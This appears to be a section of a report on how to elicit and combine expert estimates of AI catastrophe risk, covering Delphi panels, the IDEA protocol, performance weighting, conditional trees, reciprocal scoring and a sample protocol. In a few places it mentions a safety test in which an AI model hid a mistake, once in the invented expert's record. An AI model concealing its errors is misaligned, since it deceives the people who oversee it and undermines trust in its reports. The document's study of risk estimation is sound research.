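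Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful than his 10% estimate. The estimate depends on judgments that he is only somewhat better placed to make than other researchers, but as the leader of a company's alignment team, he should know whether it has a plan. Anthropic could refute the remark by publishing one. A forecaster who had assumed that a plan existed has a reason to raise their own estimate, and would have the same reason if Hubinger had reported its absence without showing fear.

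## Which ways of consulting experts reduce the influence of feeling and keep the evidence?

Organisers who consult experts can try to get more answers that other people could check, like Hubinger's remark about the missing plan. They want estimates to depend less on feeling without losing what the experts know, including things an expert noticed only because they were alarming. The main elicitation methods were mostly designed to reduce other faults, such as overconfidence and deference to senior colleagues. No known trial has measured how much any of these methods reduces the influence of dread on estimates of AI catastrophe, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

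### Questions for one expert

In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days. But when the interviewer first asked about the weather, people on rainy days reported about as much satisfaction as people on sunny days. Schwarz and Clore proposed that the question gave people another cause for their gloom, so they stopped treating it as information about their lives.

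An organiser could copy this by asking experts how they slept and how their day is going before asking about AI. These questions target incidental emotion, so an expert who discounts a bad mood discards no relevant evidence. However, mentioning the weather did not lower people's satisfaction on sunny days. If the same happened with AI, the questions would correct the estimates of gloomy experts but not those of cheerful ones.

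The original effect may also be much smaller than it looked. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable link. A later series of nine experiments on mood and life satisfaction found weak and inconsistent effects. The question is still easy to ask, but it is unlikely to change estimates much.

Asking about the source of an integral emotion, by contrast, may produce evidence. If a safety test has alarmed a researcher, the organiser should ask her about the test rather than tell her to set the alarm aside.

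Another technique is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. Asking them to be as fair as possible did little to stop them favouring the study they agreed with. Asking them whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite largely prevented this.

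An AI researcher who reads that a model hid a mistake could ask what she would have concluded if the model had admitted it. If an admission would have left her estimate unchanged, the deception should not raise it. A sceptic who finds a year without disasters reassuring could ask how far a disaster would have raised his estimate. Asking about the opposite outcome works equally well on alarm and on calm, and it makes people look at evidence they already have.

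Asking people to think of too many alternatives can backfire. In a 2002 experiment by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, participants had to think of either two or ten ways a historical war could have ended differently. Those who struggled to find ten thought the real outcome had been more predictable. An expert who has to list ten reasons why AI will be safe might likewise run out and conclude that it won't be, so it is better to ask for two or three.

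CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related proposal. Policymakers would ask an expert how strong the evidence for a risk is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. The answers give two figures, called belief and plausibility. Suppose an expert divides her confidence so that 5% rests on evidence that a catastrophe will happen, 60% rests on evidence that it won't, and the remaining 35% is uncommitted because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Her belief in the catastrophe is 5%, and its plausibility is

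100% − 60% = 40%.

A single probability would have forced her to divide the uncommitted 35% between the two outcomes, and her mood could have influenced how she did it. The gap between the two figures shows how much she doesn't know. Feeling can still affect her judgment of how strong the evidence is, and a government that needs one number for a cost calculation still has to choose one between 5% and 40%.

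Estimating risk and benefit separately, which is meant to counter the affect heuristic, doesn't seem to work. When Skagerlund and colleagues had different people rate the risks and the benefits of the same activities, the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was as strong as when one group rated both. The activity itself apparently evokes the feeling, so asking about only one side doesn't keep it out. Experts would probably do better to estimate risk and benefit for the same precisely described future, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did when it forecast both large gains and greater danger from rapid progress.

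### Separate the storytellers from the estimators

Someone who has spent weeks making a story about AI catastrophe plausible is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent division of labour. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government office, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. They also keep updating their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events, publishes them with the story, and starts on another.

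This proposal is modelled on an exercise in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. It did not ask how likely such a bombing was, so the exercise is no precedent for estimating probabilities, the part of the proposal that matters most for AI estimates.

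Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies only on history misses most of the imagined ones. For one type of catastrophe,

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event.

Suppose underwriters think an imagined attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If an analyst who never writes scenarios has a 25% chance of noticing this risk, they will underestimate losses by $1.5 billion a year on average. Each new scenario therefore corrects an underestimate, provided the underwriters price it properly.

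Carpenter and colleagues also consider writers who are too anxious. If the underwriters share that anxiety, a frightening story inflates the total, and ignoring the story would have given a more accurate estimate. If the underwriters are sceptical, they can give the story a probability near zero. The procedure improves the estimate if the underwriters' correction is larger than the amount the story would otherwise have added.

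That conclusion assumes that underwriters get better at spotting an inflated probability as the imagined disaster gets bigger. *Dark Speculation* presents a mathematical model and does not test the procedure on real underwriters. Wright, Bolger and Rowe's underwriters were good at ranking causes of death but had trouble putting numbers on them, even in their own line of work. The forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written the sentence about Poland, but reading it still more than tripled their average estimate. Separating the two jobs keeps the author's attachment to the story out of the estimate, but the story can still sway the underwriters who read it. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in causal detail, which could increase this effect. Underwriters could reduce it by estimating the probability of the broad outcome before they see any story.

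Dividing the work between scenario writers and underwriters also loses knowledge. A biologist who writes a scenario about a pathogen may know which step usually fails in a laboratory, but the underwriter will learn this only if the scenario mentions it. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave slow changes in risk out of their model, so it would not cover a gradual handover of decisions to machines. They accept that writers may favour dramatic or familiar events, and they recommend varied teams and audits of how the scenarios are chosen.

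### Delphi

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, gathers judgments from a group without letting its most senior or confident members dominate. Experts answer privately and give reasons. Organisers then share the range of answers and the reasons anonymously, and the experts answer again. Most studies repeat this two or three times.

In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials of the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of these trials asked students general knowledge questions, which suit the method because participants can learn facts from each other, but experts on AI extinction have no fact to share that would settle the question.

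In the largest Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 types of risk in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and could read other experts' comments and an AI-written summary. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

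Some experts changed their minds after reading the comments. One gave governments and regulators a higher rating for responsibility for unequal AI performance after deciding that only they can set binding standards. But another, after reading the majority's view on how vulnerable companies are to false information, wrote, "I stand by my rating". In the main text, Saeri and colleagues give the final probabilities but not how far they had moved since the first round, though others could work this out from the data they published. Any movement may understate how much the experts learned, because the form already contained their previous answers and it was easiest to leave them unchanged.

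Anonymity keeps an expert's reputation out of the discussion, but it doesn't make the comments less vivid. One summary of views on AI systems with their own goals quoted an expert's warning of "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" and reported that others thought such goals implausible. A summary like this can spread one member's frightening or dismissive phrase to the whole panel. Hiding names also removes useful information, such as whether a comment on pathogens comes from a virologist.

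Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, which could have affected the ratings. The results for overreliance on AI may reflect this kind of influence. It ranked eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by severity when specialists rated it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to how salient a risk was outside their own field, or cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

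The five levels of harm could also have inflated the probabilities. An expert who spread the points evenly would give 20% to "catastrophic", and the panel's two highest averages for that level were close to this, at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The match may be a coincidence, but three rounds may not correct a bias that every member gets from the same form.

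Experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. Exposing them is still useful, because a panel that reached agreement would have hidden from policymakers how inconclusive the evidence is.

### Four questions and a discussion

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to use it for AI. Each expert first studies the background material alone, estimates every quantity and writes down their reasons. The organisers then compare the estimates and direct the discussion to the largest disagreements. Afterwards the experts estimate again in private, and the organisers combine the results.

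According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to produce agreement. In that study, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that an imaginary AI model could solve on a test of hacking skills. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in building and deploying malware. Organisers repeated the question with harder tasks. This method has experts think about a particular skill and its consequences, which leaves less room for a general feeling about AI. However, each answer covers only one step on one route to harm.

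IDEA also has a procedure against overconfidence. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that experts were less overconfident when they answered these four questions than when they had to supply a range for a fixed level of confidence. Organisers can then stretch or shrink each range to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10%, her limits are 5% and 20%, and she is 60% confident in them. At a standard level of 80%, her limits become

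10% − (10% − 5%) × 80/60 ≈ 3.3%

10% + (20% − 10%) × 80/60 ≈ 23.3%.

Stretching the range this way is a rule of thumb that assumes the range widens in proportion to confidence. It also leaves the best guess unchanged, so an expert whose dread has raised hers from 2% to 10% will still have the wrong best guess, with a wider range around it.

Giving estimates can be a lot of work for experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that nine cybersecurity experts took part in two rounds, and that one model of ransomware attacks on small companies required 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons. Experts may rely more on feeling in later estimates as they tire.

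Some researchers would replace human experts with language models, an appealing idea because few people know both AI and the fields it might disrupt. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of language models that can produce thousands of estimates. It also mentions earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's and tended to be higher. If Kauk is right that language models echo human writing about AI risk, they will also repeat any dread or complacency in it, and they can't add what an engineer has recently seen but not written down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 22 specialists, leaves the value of simulated experts as an open question.

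### Giving more weight to people who pass a test

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) summarises his method as combining experts' judgments according to their calibration and information, meaning how accurate and how precise they are. Alongside the real questions, experts answer about ten test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one they give a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time and below the high value 95% of the time.

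Cooke measures how far an expert's results differ from these shares with

discrepancy = sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four ranges,

where s is the share of true answers that fell in a range and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Suppose that expert A's ten true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four ranges, and expert B's fall 2, 3, 3 and 2. A's discrepancy is 0.04, which gives a score of about 0.83. B was surprised four times when one surprise would be normal, so B's discrepancy is 0.31 and the score is about 0.10.

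Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If B's narrow ranges have an information score of 2.0 and A's have 1.5, the weights are 0.20 and 1.24, so A gets about 86% of the total. In the usual version, experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in 2017 on 33 professional studies, none about AI extinction. They calculated weights from most of the test questions and used those weights to predict the answers to the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and precision. But they scored better because their ranges were much narrower, and they were less well calibrated than equal weights on the held-back questions. That is a mixed result for a risk like AI catastrophe, where false precision is a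 serious danger.

The larger difficulty is finding suitable test questions for AI. Organisers can ask about next year's spending on chips or a model's score on a coming test, but an expert can answer these very well and still let dread or pride govern an estimate of extinction. Giving more accurate forecasters more weight would probably have changed the 2022 tournament's long-run estimates very little, since their estimates were not consistently higher or lower than those of the other forecasters.

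The method could also discard rare knowledge. The only panel member who understands a particular weakness in power grids may know little about chip sales, fail the test and get no weight. Organisers could reduce this problem by testing and weighting experts separately for each step of a risk. To look for the influence of feeling, they could include test questions about frightening but well-recorded events, such as the number of deaths in past industrial accidents, and check whether an expert's answers are consistently too high or too low.

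### Working with someone who disagrees

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might settle disagreements that Delphi can't. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its tournament, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

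The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried estimate therefore went from 250 times the sceptical one to 167 times. Even this movement was not all due to the arguments, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

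Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap. A passing mood is also unlikely to last eight weeks in 22 people. Lasting feelings could explain part of the gap, but the participants also differed in how they reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and trusted long theoretical arguments more. The groups' estimates were closer over a longer period. Their median probabilities of severe harm from AI within a thousand years were 40% and 30%, using a broader definition that included large falls in population or well-being.

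The method discards very little evidence, because participants hear each other's full case. It produces two numbers, which is a weakness when the aim is a single estimate. The organisers also chose people who disagreed, and found the worried participants through staff of the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so the results are weak evidence about researchers with moderate views.

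### Naming in advance what would change an estimate

A conditional tree links an estimate to a set of events and records how the estimate would change if each event happened. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 and named events, at least 10% likely, that would change the estimate substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding whether each event had happened. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and what they would believe about extinction afterwards.

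For example, someone at 25% might see a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If it did not happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The figures are consistent because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

McCaslin and colleagues measured a question's value by how much its answer was expected to change people's estimates. A question about a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores low, because learning that it hasn't happened changes those estimates little. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

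A tree makes it harder for feeling to move an estimate unnoticed. Suppose a researcher writes down that only a failed safety test or a serious accident would raise her estimate much. If her estimate has doubled a year later and neither has happened, she has to find the reason. It may be a frightening book or a discouraging year at work. It may also be evidence she didn't foresee, in which case she should add it to the tree and keep the higher estimate.

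But the scores come from eight forecasters' quick guesses about their own future reactions. Nobody will know until about 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted. The highest-scoring question concerned an AI that causes large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. Such an event would be strong evidence of danger, but people can also easily imagine being frightened by it. Slow change is harder to turn into a question with a deadline, and the rule that events must be at least 10% likely excludes rare ones that would be very revealing. The process is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking fewer questions per interview.

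### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters usually earn rewards for accuracy, but nobody can judge accuracy on a question that won't be answered in time. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others described in 2021, has two groups of capable forecasters work on the same question without contact. Each group predicts the other's median and earns more the closer it gets. The idea is that the best way to predict a careful group that is trying to be right is to work out the right answer yourself.

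On questions with checkable answers, Karger and his co-authors found that reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary rewards for accuracy did. It should also filter out personal moods, since an expert has no reason to expect the other group to share theirs. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a version of it, asking participants to predict the forecasts of experts and superforecasters.

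Rewarding experts for predicting another group's estimate encourages conformity. Suppose an engineer has seen an unpublished test and thinks the risk is 20%, but expects the other group, which doesn't know about the test, to say 2%. She will earn the most by answering 2%, which leaves out what she knows. A confident sceptic with a private reason to say 0.1% has the same incentive to move up to 2%. Shared feelings also remain in the estimates. If both groups have read the same alarming book, or work in offices where nobody worries about AI, each will correctly predict the other's bias and be rewarded for it. Organisers can reduce these problems by also asking for each person's own estimate, without a reward, and comparing the two. A large gap would show that someone either has unusual evidence or is ignoring what others know.

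### Combining the answers

Organisers usually end by publishing one figure for the group. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends the pre-discussion median, to limit the influence of outliers. The median reduces the effect of a single terrified or complacent member, but also of a single member who knows something the others do not. The table compares the median with the ordinary average and with the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back to a probability.

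| Answers from ten experts | Median | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Nine say 10%, one says 0.01% | 10% | 9.0% | 5.2% |

One alarmed expert can raise the average a lot, while one very calm expert barely lowers it. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the calm expert, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. The choice of formula therefore partly determines whether alarm or calm counts for more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to the question about extinction was about three times the median.

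Suppose one expert on a panel of ten estimates 40% and the others give much lower figures. No formula for combining the answers can show whether her estimate comes from a confidential test report or a thriller, so the organisers have to ask her. If she has a report and can describe it, the other nine should revise their answers, and the median will then rise because of the evidence. If a confidentiality agreement prevents her from describing it, the organisers can publish her estimate separately with a note about the kind of evidence behind it. A median also doesn't correct for feelings that more than half the panel share, so the choice of panel members matters more than the method of combining their answers.

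### A sample protocol

The following protocol is an inference from the evidence on each of its methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for a panel of about 20 people and one clearly defined outcome with a date, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

1. The organisers recruit people who work on AI safety, people who build AI systems, and good forecasters who do neither, and they publish how they found each group. Panel members say how their income or reputation might depend on the answer.

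2. Before showing any scenario, the organisers ask for a private estimate, both as a percentage and as "1 in X", with a lowest and highest plausible value and the expert's confidence in that range. When the two formats disagree, the expert has to reconcile them.

3. Half the panel, chosen at random, describe their mood and its likely cause before giving this estimate, and the other half do so afterwards. Comparing the halves shows whether naming a mood changes the answers.

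4. Everyone then rates how alarmed and how enthusiastic they feel about AI, and lists the tests, events, papers, conversations and stories that come to mind. For each source, they say how likely it would be to exist if the danger were real and if it were not.

5. Each expert gives the two best reasons why the estimate could be too high and the two best reasons why it could be too low.

6. A separate team writes short scenarios, including slow ones and ones that end well. Panel members see them as plain lists of steps, estimate each step given the earlier ones, and say which routes are missing.

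7. The organisers circulate the estimates and sources without names, and point out when several people rely on the same source. Discussion starts with the highest and lowest estimates and deals with wording and evidence.

8. Everyone gives a second private estimate, explains any change, and names the events in the next two years that would change it again. The organisers publish every estimate beside its record, along with the median and the average, and ask again after two years.

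The table shows part of the record for an invented expert.

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 12% (1 in 8) | 7% (1 in 14) |
| Mood and its cause | Low, after a bad night's sleep | Ordinary |
| Feelings about AI, out of 10 | Alarm 8, enthusiasm 4 | Alarm 7, enthusiasm 4 |
| Main sources | A safety test in which a model hid a mistake; a novel | The same test, with its instructions |
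| Reason for change | | The testers had told the model to finish at any cost |

Her alarm barely fell, but her estimate dropped by almost half because a colleague knew something about the test. The organisers use the alarm and enthusiasm scores to decide which sources to ask about, and later to check whether feelings or sources better predicted how the estimates changed. They do not lower anyone's estimate because of a high alarm score, or raise it because of a high enthusiasm score.

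The records will contain errors. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't say what caused their judgments and give a plausible explanation instead, so an expert may credit a technical paper for a worry that began with a film. Step 4 could also make experts more alarmed by asking them to recall alarming things. Organisers could check for this by having a few panel members skip the step. Some experts will refuse to write down their feelings, or will write what looks respectable, if they expect opponents to quote the record against them. Keeping names off the published version would help, though in a panel of 20 well-known researchers, colleagues may recognise one another from the sources they cite.
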